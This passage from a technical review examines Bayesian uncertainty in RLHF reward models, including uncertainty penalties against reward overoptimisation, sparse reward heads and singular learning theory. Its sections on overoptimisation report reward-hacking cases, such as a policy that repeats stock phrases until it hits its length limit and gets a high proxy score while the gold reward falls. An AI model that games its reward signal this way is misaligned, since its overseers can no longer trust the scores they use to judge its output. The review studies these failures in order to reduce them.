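- The study leaves out the weights wᵢ to save computation, following earlier work on active learning. Since no weight exceeds 0.25, this overstates the information in every pair at least fourfold. Where data dominate the prior, u is at most half its correct size. In the example, the uncertainty of the difference would fall from 0.1 to 0.05.
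- The scale c is 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the ensemble of small networks and dropout. Half a standard deviation either side of a Gaussian mean holds only 38% of the probability.
- The printed formulas put λ on two scales. The fit averages the loss over n pairs, which makes the effective prior precision nλ, while the Hessian sums over pairs and adds λ. With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, these precisions are 620 and 0.01. If the code follows the formulas, a direction without data gets a standard deviation of 10 per unit of activation, instead of 0.04.

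Some of these errors widen the intervals and others narrow them, so the calibration figures could look good because the errors partly cancel. The study still gives useful evidence that a linear head with some measure of spread can compete with ensembles that need far more compute, but little evidence about whether an exact Gaussian posterior is calibrated.

### Reward overoptimisation

A search for high-scoring answers also finds answers that the reward model overrates. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which is called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

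For example, suppose a reward model scores 1,000 sampled answers, of which 990 are ordinary and ten are strange. The ordinary answers have true quality with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model scores them accurately, so their highest score is about 3.2. The strange answers have a true quality of −1, but their scores have errors with standard deviation 4, so the highest of them is about 5.2 on average and usually wins. Subtracting one standard deviation of uncertainty from each score lowers that 5.2 to 1.2, and the best ordinary answer wins instead. But the penalty has little effect if the strange answers have activations like those of ordinary ones, because their reported uncertainty is then small.

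*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration with Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, compresses each screen into 64 learned features, freezes them, and then samples the posterior of a linear head directly, using the Bradley-Terry model on ranked recordings of play. With 66 preference labels from 12 recordings, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Sampling was sensible here because a Gaussian approximation is hard to trust with about one label per coefficient.

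Brown and colleagues then used the posterior to evaluate different agents, including one that does nothing and so never ends the game. An agent's fifth-percentile reward is the reward it exceeds in 95% of posterior samples.

| Game and agent | Mean predicted reward | Fifth percentile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
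| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the posterior mode | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the mean favours the idle agent, but the fifth percentile demotes it. The idle agent's game runs for nearly 100,000 steps, so its summed features lie far outside the range of the recordings, where the sampled heads' predictions vary widely. In Breakout, the fifth percentile again demotes the idle agent, but it ranks the best agent last. That agent scored 401 and the best recording only 32, so its play was just as unlike the recordings. A penalty on uncertainty discourages any new behaviour, good or bad. Adding two more ranked recordings, one from each of these agents, fixed the problem by raising the best agent's fifth percentile to 289 and lowering the idle agent's to −13.5.

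### Penalties in best-of-n sampling

For language models, most tests replace the human judge with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the answers that the proxy selects.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extended the Gaussian posterior beyond the head. They fine-tuned the proxy with low-rank adapters, which keep each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a product BA of two thin matrices. A Laplace approximation over the adapter weights gives a covariance Σ. To get the uncertainty of a reward, they approximated the network as linear in those weights near the mode. The reward then has variance gᵀΣg, where g is its gradient with respect to the weights. For a linear head the gradient is z, so the formula reduces to zᵀH⁻¹z.

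The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxy had 70 million. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n raised the gold reward at first, but lowered it when n was very large. Subtracting k times the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy reward gave considerably higher gold rewards at very large n. The two penalties performed similarly, but large values of k did more harm with the standard deviation.

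The two penalties also treat shared uncertainty differently. In the two-feature example, the standard deviations of the two answers are 1.503 and 1.5, so the first answer's penalty is only 0.003k larger, even though its advantage is uncertain by 0.1. The uncertainty from the shared prompt is so large that it hides the uncertainty about the difference between the answers. Measuring each reward relative to a fixed reference answer for the same prompt would avoid this.

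In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues report that their method reached the highest gold reward when nothing else limited how far the language model could drift during training. To illustrate drift without a penalty, they show a model that was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It repeated phrases such as "ensure integrity and quality" until it reached its length limit. The response received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

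More recent best-of-n results are less encouraging. Liu, Lu and Sun took up to 128 answers and chose the one whose reward interval had the highest lower end. The table shows the average gold reward of the chosen answers.

| Answers per prompt | Highest reward | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

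The lower bound did better at every size, by 0.7% to 2.2%, and in 12 of 15 further comparisons that also penalised short or atypical answers. These averages are reported without standard errors. More importantly, both columns fall by about 50 between 40 and 128 answers, so using the interval raised the curve slightly but did not slow the overoptimisation.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

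*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of uncertainty in full reinforcement learning. The baseline samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

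One alternative penalises disagreement among three reward models. Another, AdvPO, is closest to the Gaussian posterior: it uses the last-layer activations of the preference data to build a confidence region for the reward, then optimises against a pessimistic reward within it. Their own method, SignCert-PO, considers how far the head's weights would have to move to reverse the sign of an answer's advantage A:

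Δ = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖,

where z̄ is the group's average activation vector. It multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which shrinks updates whose sign is fragile and reverses the most fragile ones.

The table shows the share of answers that the gold model rated higher than a human-written reference. The first four columns cover a summarisation task, and the last two cover general instructions from AlpacaFarm.

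| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No uncertainty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
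| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty made results worse in all four summarisation runs. The ensemble's three members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but larger members did not help the 1B Pythia model either. AdvPO clearly beat the baseline in four columns, tied in one and lost in one. Some entries come from a single run, and repeated runs of the same method often differed by several points. Each method's settings were also tuned on the gold model's win rate, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

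SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in every column, although it uses no preference data to decide which directions are uncertain. With a Gaussian posterior, the natural counterpart of Δ is |A| divided by √((z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z̄)), the number of posterior standard deviations between the advantage and zero. This would be proportional to Δ if H were a multiple of the identity matrix. SignCert-PO therefore omits the part of the posterior that comes from data but still subtracts z̄, which cancels whatever the answers share. Its success suggests that working with differences, or judging each answer separately, may matter more than an accurate covariance. Nobody has yet tested the version with H, and doing so would separate these explanations.

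These methods do not replace the usual penalty in reinforcement learning, which is κ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting point. When Ono and colleagues lowered κ from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not they used SignCert-PO.

### How large a penalty the posterior justifies

The tests above choose the size of the penalty by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from κ. They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward's posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of κ times the divergence of Q from p. The worst case has Q proportional to p(r)exp(−r/κ), and the resulting effective reward is

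−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)],

with the average taken over p. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ − v/(2κ).

Three common rules for ensembles are special cases. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's average as κ grows, and the lowest reward that any member gives as κ approaches zero. The usual variance penalty is the Gaussian formula with a freely chosen multiplier in place of 1/(2κ). For an ensemble of five, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, which favours a Gaussian head whose variance has a closed form.

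The formula makes calibration critical. At κ = 0.01, if the correct standard deviation is 0.1, the penalty should be 0.5 reward units. Reporting twice that standard deviation raises the penalty to 2, and using the separate uncertainty of 1.5 from the two-feature example raises it to more than 100. Hahami and colleagues present no experiments, so it remains open whether 1/(2κ) works better than a tuned multiplier on a real reward model.

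The penalty does not follow from Bayesian reasoning alone, because their derivation also assumes an adversary. A second derivation, which treats high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averages over the posterior, gives μ + v/(2κ), a bonus for uncertainty. Someone who wants only the highest expected reward should use μ and ignore v. If the prior and the linear model were right, the answer with the highest posterior mean would be the best choice on average, however many answers it was chosen from. The case for a penalty is therefore that developers dislike bad surprises or do not trust the model. If they do not trust the model, the variance is also in doubt because it comes from that model, and it can reveal errors only in directions that the model already treats as uncertain.

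### Choosing which pairs to label

Active labelling can tolerate a less accurate posterior, since a poorly chosen pair wastes a label but does not corrupt the language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* draws one head from the Laplace posterior and takes the candidate answer that scores highest under it. It then chooses a second answer to compare with the first, giving weight α to how strong the second answer is and weight 1 − α to how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is. The baseline picks two answers at random. A separate reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels.

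| Labelled pairs | Random pairs | α = 0 (uncertainty only) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (strength only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The figures are the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Every active setting beat random choice, but the best result with 3,500 labels came from the setting that ignores the variance when choosing the rival. That setting still uses the posterior in the random draw that selects the first answer. The experiment had no control that picks strong answers from the point estimate alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the posterior. The samples are also small. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the baseline did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400.

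## Sparse reward models and what a posterior would add

Preference data often seem to depend on only a few features, whereas a Gaussian prior on a reward head assumes that every feature matters a little. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues described seven preference datasets with sparse-autoencoder features and found that a small number of them account for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 concepts, such as a multi-paragraph answer with headers. If so, a sparse head should need fewer comparisons, and people could read its weights one by one.

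### Fewer comparisons for a sparse reward

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out how many comparisons sparsity saves. Their sparse random utility model sets

P(first answer preferred) = F(θᵀ(z₁ − z₂)),

where at most s of the p weights in θ are nonzero. F can be the logistic function, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, or the normal distribution function. They measure error as the average squared error in the reward difference over the training pairs. Ignoring constants, it shrinks at these rates:

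| Assumption and method | Error |
|---|---|
| Any weight can be nonzero, best possible method | p/n |
| s nonzero weights, best possible method | s log(p/s)/n |
| s nonzero weights, lasso penalty | √(s log p/n) |
| s nonzero weights, lasso penalty, features not too correlated | s log p/n |

With 2,048 activations and ten nonzero weights, sparsity cuts the best possible error by a factor of about 38. The method that achieves this searches every set of ten features, which is infeasible, but the lasso comes close when its extra condition holds. The constants are large, though, so the explicit bound for the last row is uninformative below about 147,000 pairs. With fewer pairs the bound is above 4, and the squared error cannot exceed 4 anyway if the weights and the feature differences both have length at most 1.

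The lasso estimator minimises the average logistic loss plus β Σⱼ|θⱼ|, with β proportional to 1/√n. It is therefore the posterior mode under a double-exponential prior with λ = nβ. The error bounds apply only to this mode, and draws from the full posterior can lie much farther from the true θ.

In simulations with 100 features, the lasso had a lower error than maximum likelihood, especially with few nonzero weights and few pairs. Yao and colleagues then trained heads on 2,048 frozen activations from Llama-3.2-1B, and the lasso penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. They compared these with heads trained without the lasso penalty, not heads with a tuned squared penalty, so this result does not show that a double-exponential prior beats a Gaussian one.

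The number of selected activations also grew with the data, from about 92 with 800 pairs to 154 with 3,200. This suggests that the reward is not sparse in raw activations, whose axes have no special meaning. If the reward depended on only ten activations, there would be no obvious reason for the number selected to grow.

When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, the penalty on the last layer raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and two datasets. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Yao and colleagues reported the best result from the 13 penalty strengths they tried.

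### Reading the reward off named features

A dictionary offers more meaningful coordinates. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trained autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter preference model to find the features that move its reward most. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the dictionary into the reward model itself. They call the result SARM, and they train it in three steps:

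1. Train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has about 49,000 features, of which 144 are active at a time.
2. Discard the layers above it, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and add a linear head on its features.
3. Train the head and the remaining lower layers on 80,000 preference pairs.

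The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference comparisons, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the dictionary helps accuracy as well as interpretation.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reader can trace each reward to a few named features. GPT-4o named each feature after seeing texts that activate it. A feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. The names are less certain than the weights. For example, the feature named "ethical considerations" (+0.00071) also fires on a stock closing line that invites further questions.

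They also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the change shows where the feature is active, but not whether annotators care about it.

Uncertainty matters more when there are fewer labels. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained reward heads on about 1,000 labelled pairs. It kept 128 features that fire more often in preferred answers and 128 that fire more often in rejected ones, then fed the activation's projections onto these features' directions into a small neural network. This method had the highest accuracy of the reward models tested on truthfulness questions, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets.

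Their selection step has no error bars. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features that each fire in 10% of answers, regardless of quality. With 1,000 preferred and 1,000 rejected answers, about 128 of these features would fire at least 3.2 percentage points more often in the preferred answers by chance.

### What an interval on one weight would decide

Suppose a SARM-style head has a positive weight on a feature for long answers. The head then certainly scores longer answers higher, other features being equal. It is uncertain whether the annotators' choices support that weight, or whether another sample of comparisons could have reversed its sign.

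Suppose 100 training pairs differ in the length feature by one unit each, and annotators chose the longer answer in 58 of them. If nothing else differs, the estimated weight is log(58/42) = 0.32. With a weak prior, its 95% credible interval runs from −0.07 to 0.72. Because this interval includes zero, a developer should not conclude that annotators prefer longer answers, but could collect more pairs that differ in length. If annotators chose the longer answer in 580 of 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from 0.20 to 0.45, and the preference would be clear. The developer might still set the weight to zero, but would be overruling the annotators rather than correcting a sampling error.

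Long answers usually contain more detail, and this correlation can widen the posterior intervals for the weights on length and detail. The useful comparisons are then between long, vague answers and short, detailed ones.

### An exponential prior in practice

In the reward model of Duan and colleagues, each answer has 1,024 non-negative factor activations, one for each head weight. The activations have the same exponential prior as the weights, with mean 1. The approximate posterior for each is a Weibull distribution, which takes only positive values and is easy to sample during training. Duan and colleagues attribute the randomness in an answer's activations to ambiguity in human preferences, and the randomness in the head weights to epistemic uncertainty.

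The widths of these distributions are hard to interpret. Training minimises the average logistic loss plus η times the divergence from the priors, with η = 0.00001. For the head weights, Bayes' rule implies a multiplier of 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. With 40,000 pairs this is 0.000025, so the prior has 40% of its proper influence, and with 400,000 pairs it has four times its proper influence. Each answer has its own activations, so their proper multiplier is about 1, and η almost removes their prior. Randomness in the activations lowers the expected log likelihood, so training tends to remove it when the prior is too weak to maintain it.

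The fitted weights are also far from the prior. The three factors that Duan and colleagues describe in detail are among the 20 with the largest weights, but their weights are only about 0.03 each. The model therefore behaves more like a penalised point estimate than a Bayesian-lasso posterior.

The sparse reward model reduces some forms of reward hacking. On test pairs whose rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the model still preferred the wrong answer in most pairs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers from Gemma-2-2B, the gold reward fell at large n for the standard reward model but not for the sparse one.

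The reinforcement learning results are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues trained two language models against their reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but their averages for the starting models do not match the individual scores. Recomputed from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from a trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, probably because the model changed how it formatted answers. For the second model, four of five alternative methods had a higher recomputed average than theirs.

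A non-negative head also cannot resolve the question about length. Its weights cannot be negative, so a weight's interval can show how large an effect is but never that its sign is uncertain. One of the 20 largest weights belongs to a factor that activates on needless refusals and on harmful instructions, and that factor can only increase an answer's reward.

### How a Bayesian-lasso head would differ from a Gaussian one

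The table compares a double-exponential prior with λ = 10 and a Gaussian prior with the same variance, 0.02, for uncorrelated features that are either on or off. Each pair that differs in a feature contributes information of 0.25, the most a comparison can contribute. The last two columns give posterior means and standard deviations.

| Feature | Pairs that differ in it | Estimate without a prior | Gaussian head | Double-exponential head |
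|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no effect | 4,000 | 0 | 0 ± 0.031 | 0 ± 0.028 |
| Common, real effect | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.476 ± 0.031 | 0.490 ± 0.032 |
| Rare, no apparent effect | 40 | 0 | 0 ± 0.129 | 0 ± 0.118 |
| Rare, large apparent effect | 40 | 1 | 0.167 ± 0.129 | 0.219 ± 0.203 |
| Never fires | 0 | none | 0 ± 0.141 | 0 ± 0.141 |

With a Gaussian prior, the width of a feature's interval depends on how much information the pairs contain about that feature, but not on the estimate. With a double-exponential prior, the width also depends on the estimate, so the interval is narrower for features that seem irrelevant and wider for those that seem to matter. The difference is small for common features and largest for a rare feature with a large apparent effect. There, the Gaussian interval includes only small effects, while the double-exponential interval also includes large ones.

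If a feature never fires in the training pairs, the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior under both heads. The lasso estimate sets the weight to exactly zero, without showing that the data never tested it. In a head trained by gradient descent, such as SARM's, the weight receives no gradient from the data and so stays near its initial value. This matters when a language model optimises against the reward, because its answers may activate such features. A posterior would show extra uncertainty about the reward for those answers, but the amount would depend entirely on the chosen prior.

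The shape of the prior then matters as well as its variance. Hahami and colleagues' formula for a pessimistic reward averages exp(−r/κ) over the posterior. At κ = 0.01, a never-seen feature with activation 1 lowers the reward by 1 under the Gaussian prior. Under the double-exponential prior, the average is infinite whenever the feature's activation is at least λκ = 0.1, so the formula would rule out every answer with such an activation.

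### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared these posteriors on a reward head with known true weights. A simulation on real activations could do so:

1. Compute dictionary features for real preference pairs, such as the 80,000 behind SARM. Keep 4,096 features, including about 100 that fire only in answers held out from training.
2. Draw a true reward with 10, 100 or 1,000 nonzero weights of varied sizes. Give some of the held-out features negative weights.
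3. Simulate Bradley-Terry choices for 500, 5,000 or 50,000 pairs, with 20 datasets per setting.
4. Fit double-exponential, horseshoe and Gaussian posteriors, learning the scale of each prior from the training choices.
5. Measure the coverage of 95% intervals separately for large, small, zero and never-seen weights, and for reward differences between new answers.
6. For 1,000 new prompts, choose the best of up to 256 answers, first by posterior mean and then by the lower end of an interval for the difference from a reference answer. Compare the true rewards of the chosen answers.

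The horseshoe could take the form used in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025), where the shared scale ω also has a half-Cauchy distribution, with scale 1. The horseshoe's tails are so heavy that the weight of a feature that never appears in the data has infinite variance, so step 6 uses intervals instead of standard deviations. The regularised horseshoe, one of the priors in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021), avoids infinite variance by limiting the largest weights.

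With ten real weights, 20 datasets give 200 intervals, enough to estimate 95% coverage with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling the two sparse posteriors would take about 15 days on the workstation assumed earlier, and the fits can run in parallel. A Laplace approximation should be enough for the Gaussian prior. Because the true reward is known, step 6 needs no gold reward model, and the simulation can measure coverage directly, unlike *RewardUQ*.

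The earlier example, in which ten of 4,096 coefficients equal 8 and the rest are zero, suggests how these posteriors would behave for a sparse reward. A Gaussian prior with its variance estimated from the data gives a typical nonzero coefficient a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.8, far below the true value of 8. Its coverage of those coefficients is therefore practically zero, compared with 1.7% for the Bayesian lasso. The horseshoe should cover most of them.

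The Bayesian lasso could choose good answers even though its intervals miss nearly every real weight. In the same example, its posterior mean for a new text correlates at about 0.85 with the true score, compared with 0.37 under any Gaussian prior with equal variances. Choosing the text with the highest posterior mean out of 128 would raise the true score by about 2.2 standard deviations with the Bayesian lasso and 1.0 with the Gaussian. The simulation should also include true rewards that point in random directions in the raw activations, because the Gaussian prior would have the advantage there.

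## What a last-layer posterior leaves out in a deep network

A posterior over the head treats the activations as known and the linear formula as correct. A real reward may not be linear in the activations, although a simulation can make it so. The activations are also learned from limited data, and another training run would give different ones.

### Three parts of the error

Let r\*(x) be the true reward of an input x, and let z(x) be the activations that the trained network computes for it. Write θ̂ for the fitted head, θ_z for the head that unlimited labels would give on the same activations, and r°(x) for the best reward function that any setting of the network's weights could produce. The error then splits exactly:

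θ̂ᵀz(x) − r\*(x) = (θ̂ − θ_z)ᵀz(x) + [θ_zᵀz(x) − r°(x)] + [r°(x) − r\*(x)].

The term with θ̂ − θ_z is the error in the head's weights, which comes from having few labels. The difference between θ_zᵀz(x) and r°(x) is feature error, which occurs because training produced activations that lack something the reward depends on. The difference between r°(x) and r\*(x) is misspecification, which remains even with the best possible weights.

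A last-layer posterior measures only the error in the head's weights, and its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. More labels don't reduce error in the features while the rest of the network stays frozen, and they don't remove misspecification even if the whole network is retrained.

Suppose a network gives every fluent mathematical proof the same activation, z = 1. The true reward is 1 for a correct proof and −1 for a flawed one, and 90% of the training proofs are correct. Human ratings equal the true reward plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the reward head has one weight with a flat prior. As ratings accumulate, the estimated reward for every fluent proof approaches 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

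| Ratings | 95% interval for any proof | Distance to a flawed proof's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 18 posterior standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 180 posterior standard deviations |

Estimating the noise from the ratings would barely help, because mixing correct and flawed proofs raises the ratings' standard deviation only from 1 to 1.17. The interval is also the same whether the network fails to separate the two because of feature error, where a different training run would have separated them, or misspecification, where the network is too small to check a proof.

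Training several networks can reveal some of the feature error. Suppose five training runs score an answer at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 relative to a reference answer, and each run's last-layer posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between runs is 0.225 and the variance within each run is 0.01, so a single last-layer posterior accounts for about 4% of the total variance. But if all five networks give correct and flawed proofs the same activation, they will all make the same error, and the variance between runs won't reveal it.

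### Why a Gaussian does not fit a network's weights

One remedy is a posterior over every weight in the network. For simpler models, such a posterior becomes approximately Gaussian as the sample grows. This requires that different parameters always give different predictions and that the Fisher information matrix be positive definite (Watanabe, 2012, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*). A model that meets both conditions is called regular, and any other model singular.

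The Fisher information matrix I describes how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters w move away from their best value w₀. Near that value, the log likelihood is approximately

constant − (n/2)(w − w₀)ᵀI(w − w₀),

so the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance I⁻¹/n. If I has no curvature in some direction, it has no inverse and the formula breaks down.

Even a network with two weights, y = abx + ε, where ε has variance 1, has a singular Fisher matrix. The labels determine only the product ab, so doubling a and halving b changes no prediction. The Fisher matrix is the mean of x² times a matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), whose determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for every a and b. If the true product is 1, the posterior lies along a curved ridge, and a Gaussian can follow only a straight line. If the true product is 0, the best-fitting weights form a cross from the lines a = 0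 and b = 0.

In larger networks, many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

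Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. A sampler needs to visit only one of these copies, because they all give the same predictions. Posterior modes that are not copies of one another matter more, because they can fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for a new input.

An ordinary Laplace approximation also fails for the Bayesian lasso, but for a different reason. As Michoel points out, the prior puts a corner in the log posterior, while the Fisher matrix remains positive definite. The log posterior therefore still has a single peak, and the stationary phase method can handle the corner. With fewer labels than features, XᵀX is not invertible, but its flat directions are straight lines that are the same everywhere. A ridge term removes them, as do enough new labels if no features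 are exact duplicates. In a network, the likelihood itself is degenerate, its flat directions curve and cross, and more labels do not remove them.

Freezing everything below the head avoids this problem, because the model is then linear in its remaining weights. Murfet and colleagues expected a Laplace approximation to be sound for the last layer alone but invalid for the last two together. The weights of the last two layers multiply each other, as a and b do in the small example.

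### The learning coefficient

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior, and researchers use it to compare models. For a regular model with p parameters, minus its logarithm is approximately

nLₙ(ŵ) + (p/2) log n,

where Lₙ is the average loss per label and ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Watanabe gives the corresponding result for singular models:

nLₙ(w₀) + Λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n.

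Λ is the learning coefficient, usually written λ, and m is a positive integer called its multiplicity. If the network can represent the truth exactly, Λ is at most p/2 and can be much smaller.

The coefficient Λ describes how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss falls. In the network y = abx + ε with a true product of 0, the excess loss is proportional to (ab)². If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the area where |ab| is below 0.1 is 1.32, and the area where it is below 0.01 is 0.22. Reducing the allowed loss by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the area only about sixfold, whereas it would shrink the area a hundredfold in a regular two-parameter model. Here Λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while p/2 = 1. In Watanabe's three-parameter example, Λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2.

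A smaller coefficient Λ also means better predictions from the full posterior. When the network can represent the truth, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected Kullback-Leibler error of about Λ/n. A point estimate has an error of C/n, where C equals Λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one. Murfet and colleagues tested this on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They froze the early layers and sampled only the last one or two, which still improved on the point estimate. Their Laplace approximations had errors at least ten times those of the other methods.

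Singular learning theory does not provide a corrected interval for a reward, because the learning coefficient summarises a whole model and depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's theorem also requires a condition that holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution. The condition can fail if the model is singular and cannot represent that distribution, which is probably the case for a large reward model.

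### What sampled network posteriors look like

The most thorough measurements come from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method proposes each new set of weights by simulating the motion of a particle on a surface defined by the log posterior. For a 20-layer image classifier, each draw took 70,248 simulation steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images. The run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set in ordinary training.

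Three independent chains gave similar predictions but did not fully agree on the weights. A standard diagnostic compares the variance of all chains pooled with the variance within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some weights. In a two-dimensional slice through three draws from one chain, the draws fell in what looked like three separate peaks. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that high-probability regions connect many different solutions, which a single Gaussian would mostly miss.

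The sampled posterior had better accuracy and log likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images, with similar calibration. But it was the worst method tested on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and a single conventionally trained network did better when the corruption was severe. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same draws and found that accuracy on some corruptions differed by up to 8% between chains, far more than between draws within a chain. Extending a posterior from the last layer to the whole network therefore does not by itself make it reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

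#### Heavy-tailed priors and cold posteriors

Putting a double-exponential prior on every weight of a network has had mixed results. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) first trained networks without a prior and found that the weights of fully connected networks had a heavier-tailed distribution than a Gaussian, close to a double-exponential. They then sampled posteriors under several priors. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors generally reduced the error, but calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on the other. In convolutional networks, Gaussian priors did better in almost every comparison.

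Fortuin and colleagues were also trying to explain the cold-posterior effect, in which colder posteriors predict better, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported in 2020. A colder posterior is one raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, which makes it narrower. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every label, and the prior, ten times. If the model and the sampling were right, T = 1 should predict best on average. Heavy-tailed priors removed the effect in fully connected networks, which suggested that the Gaussian prior caused it there. Izmailov and colleagues instead traced it largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In their temperature test on film reviews, without augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log likelihood.

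Later work has not settled on one cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) found better performance at lower temperatures in Bayesian reinforcement learning on simple video games. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect in classification to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned augmentation off and varied the prior, the temperature and the approximation on three image datasets. Gaussian, double-exponential, Cauchy and Student-t priors gave nearly the same results. The approximation mattered much more. Cooling helped mean-field variational inference a lot but made less difference to methods that train several networks and push them apart.

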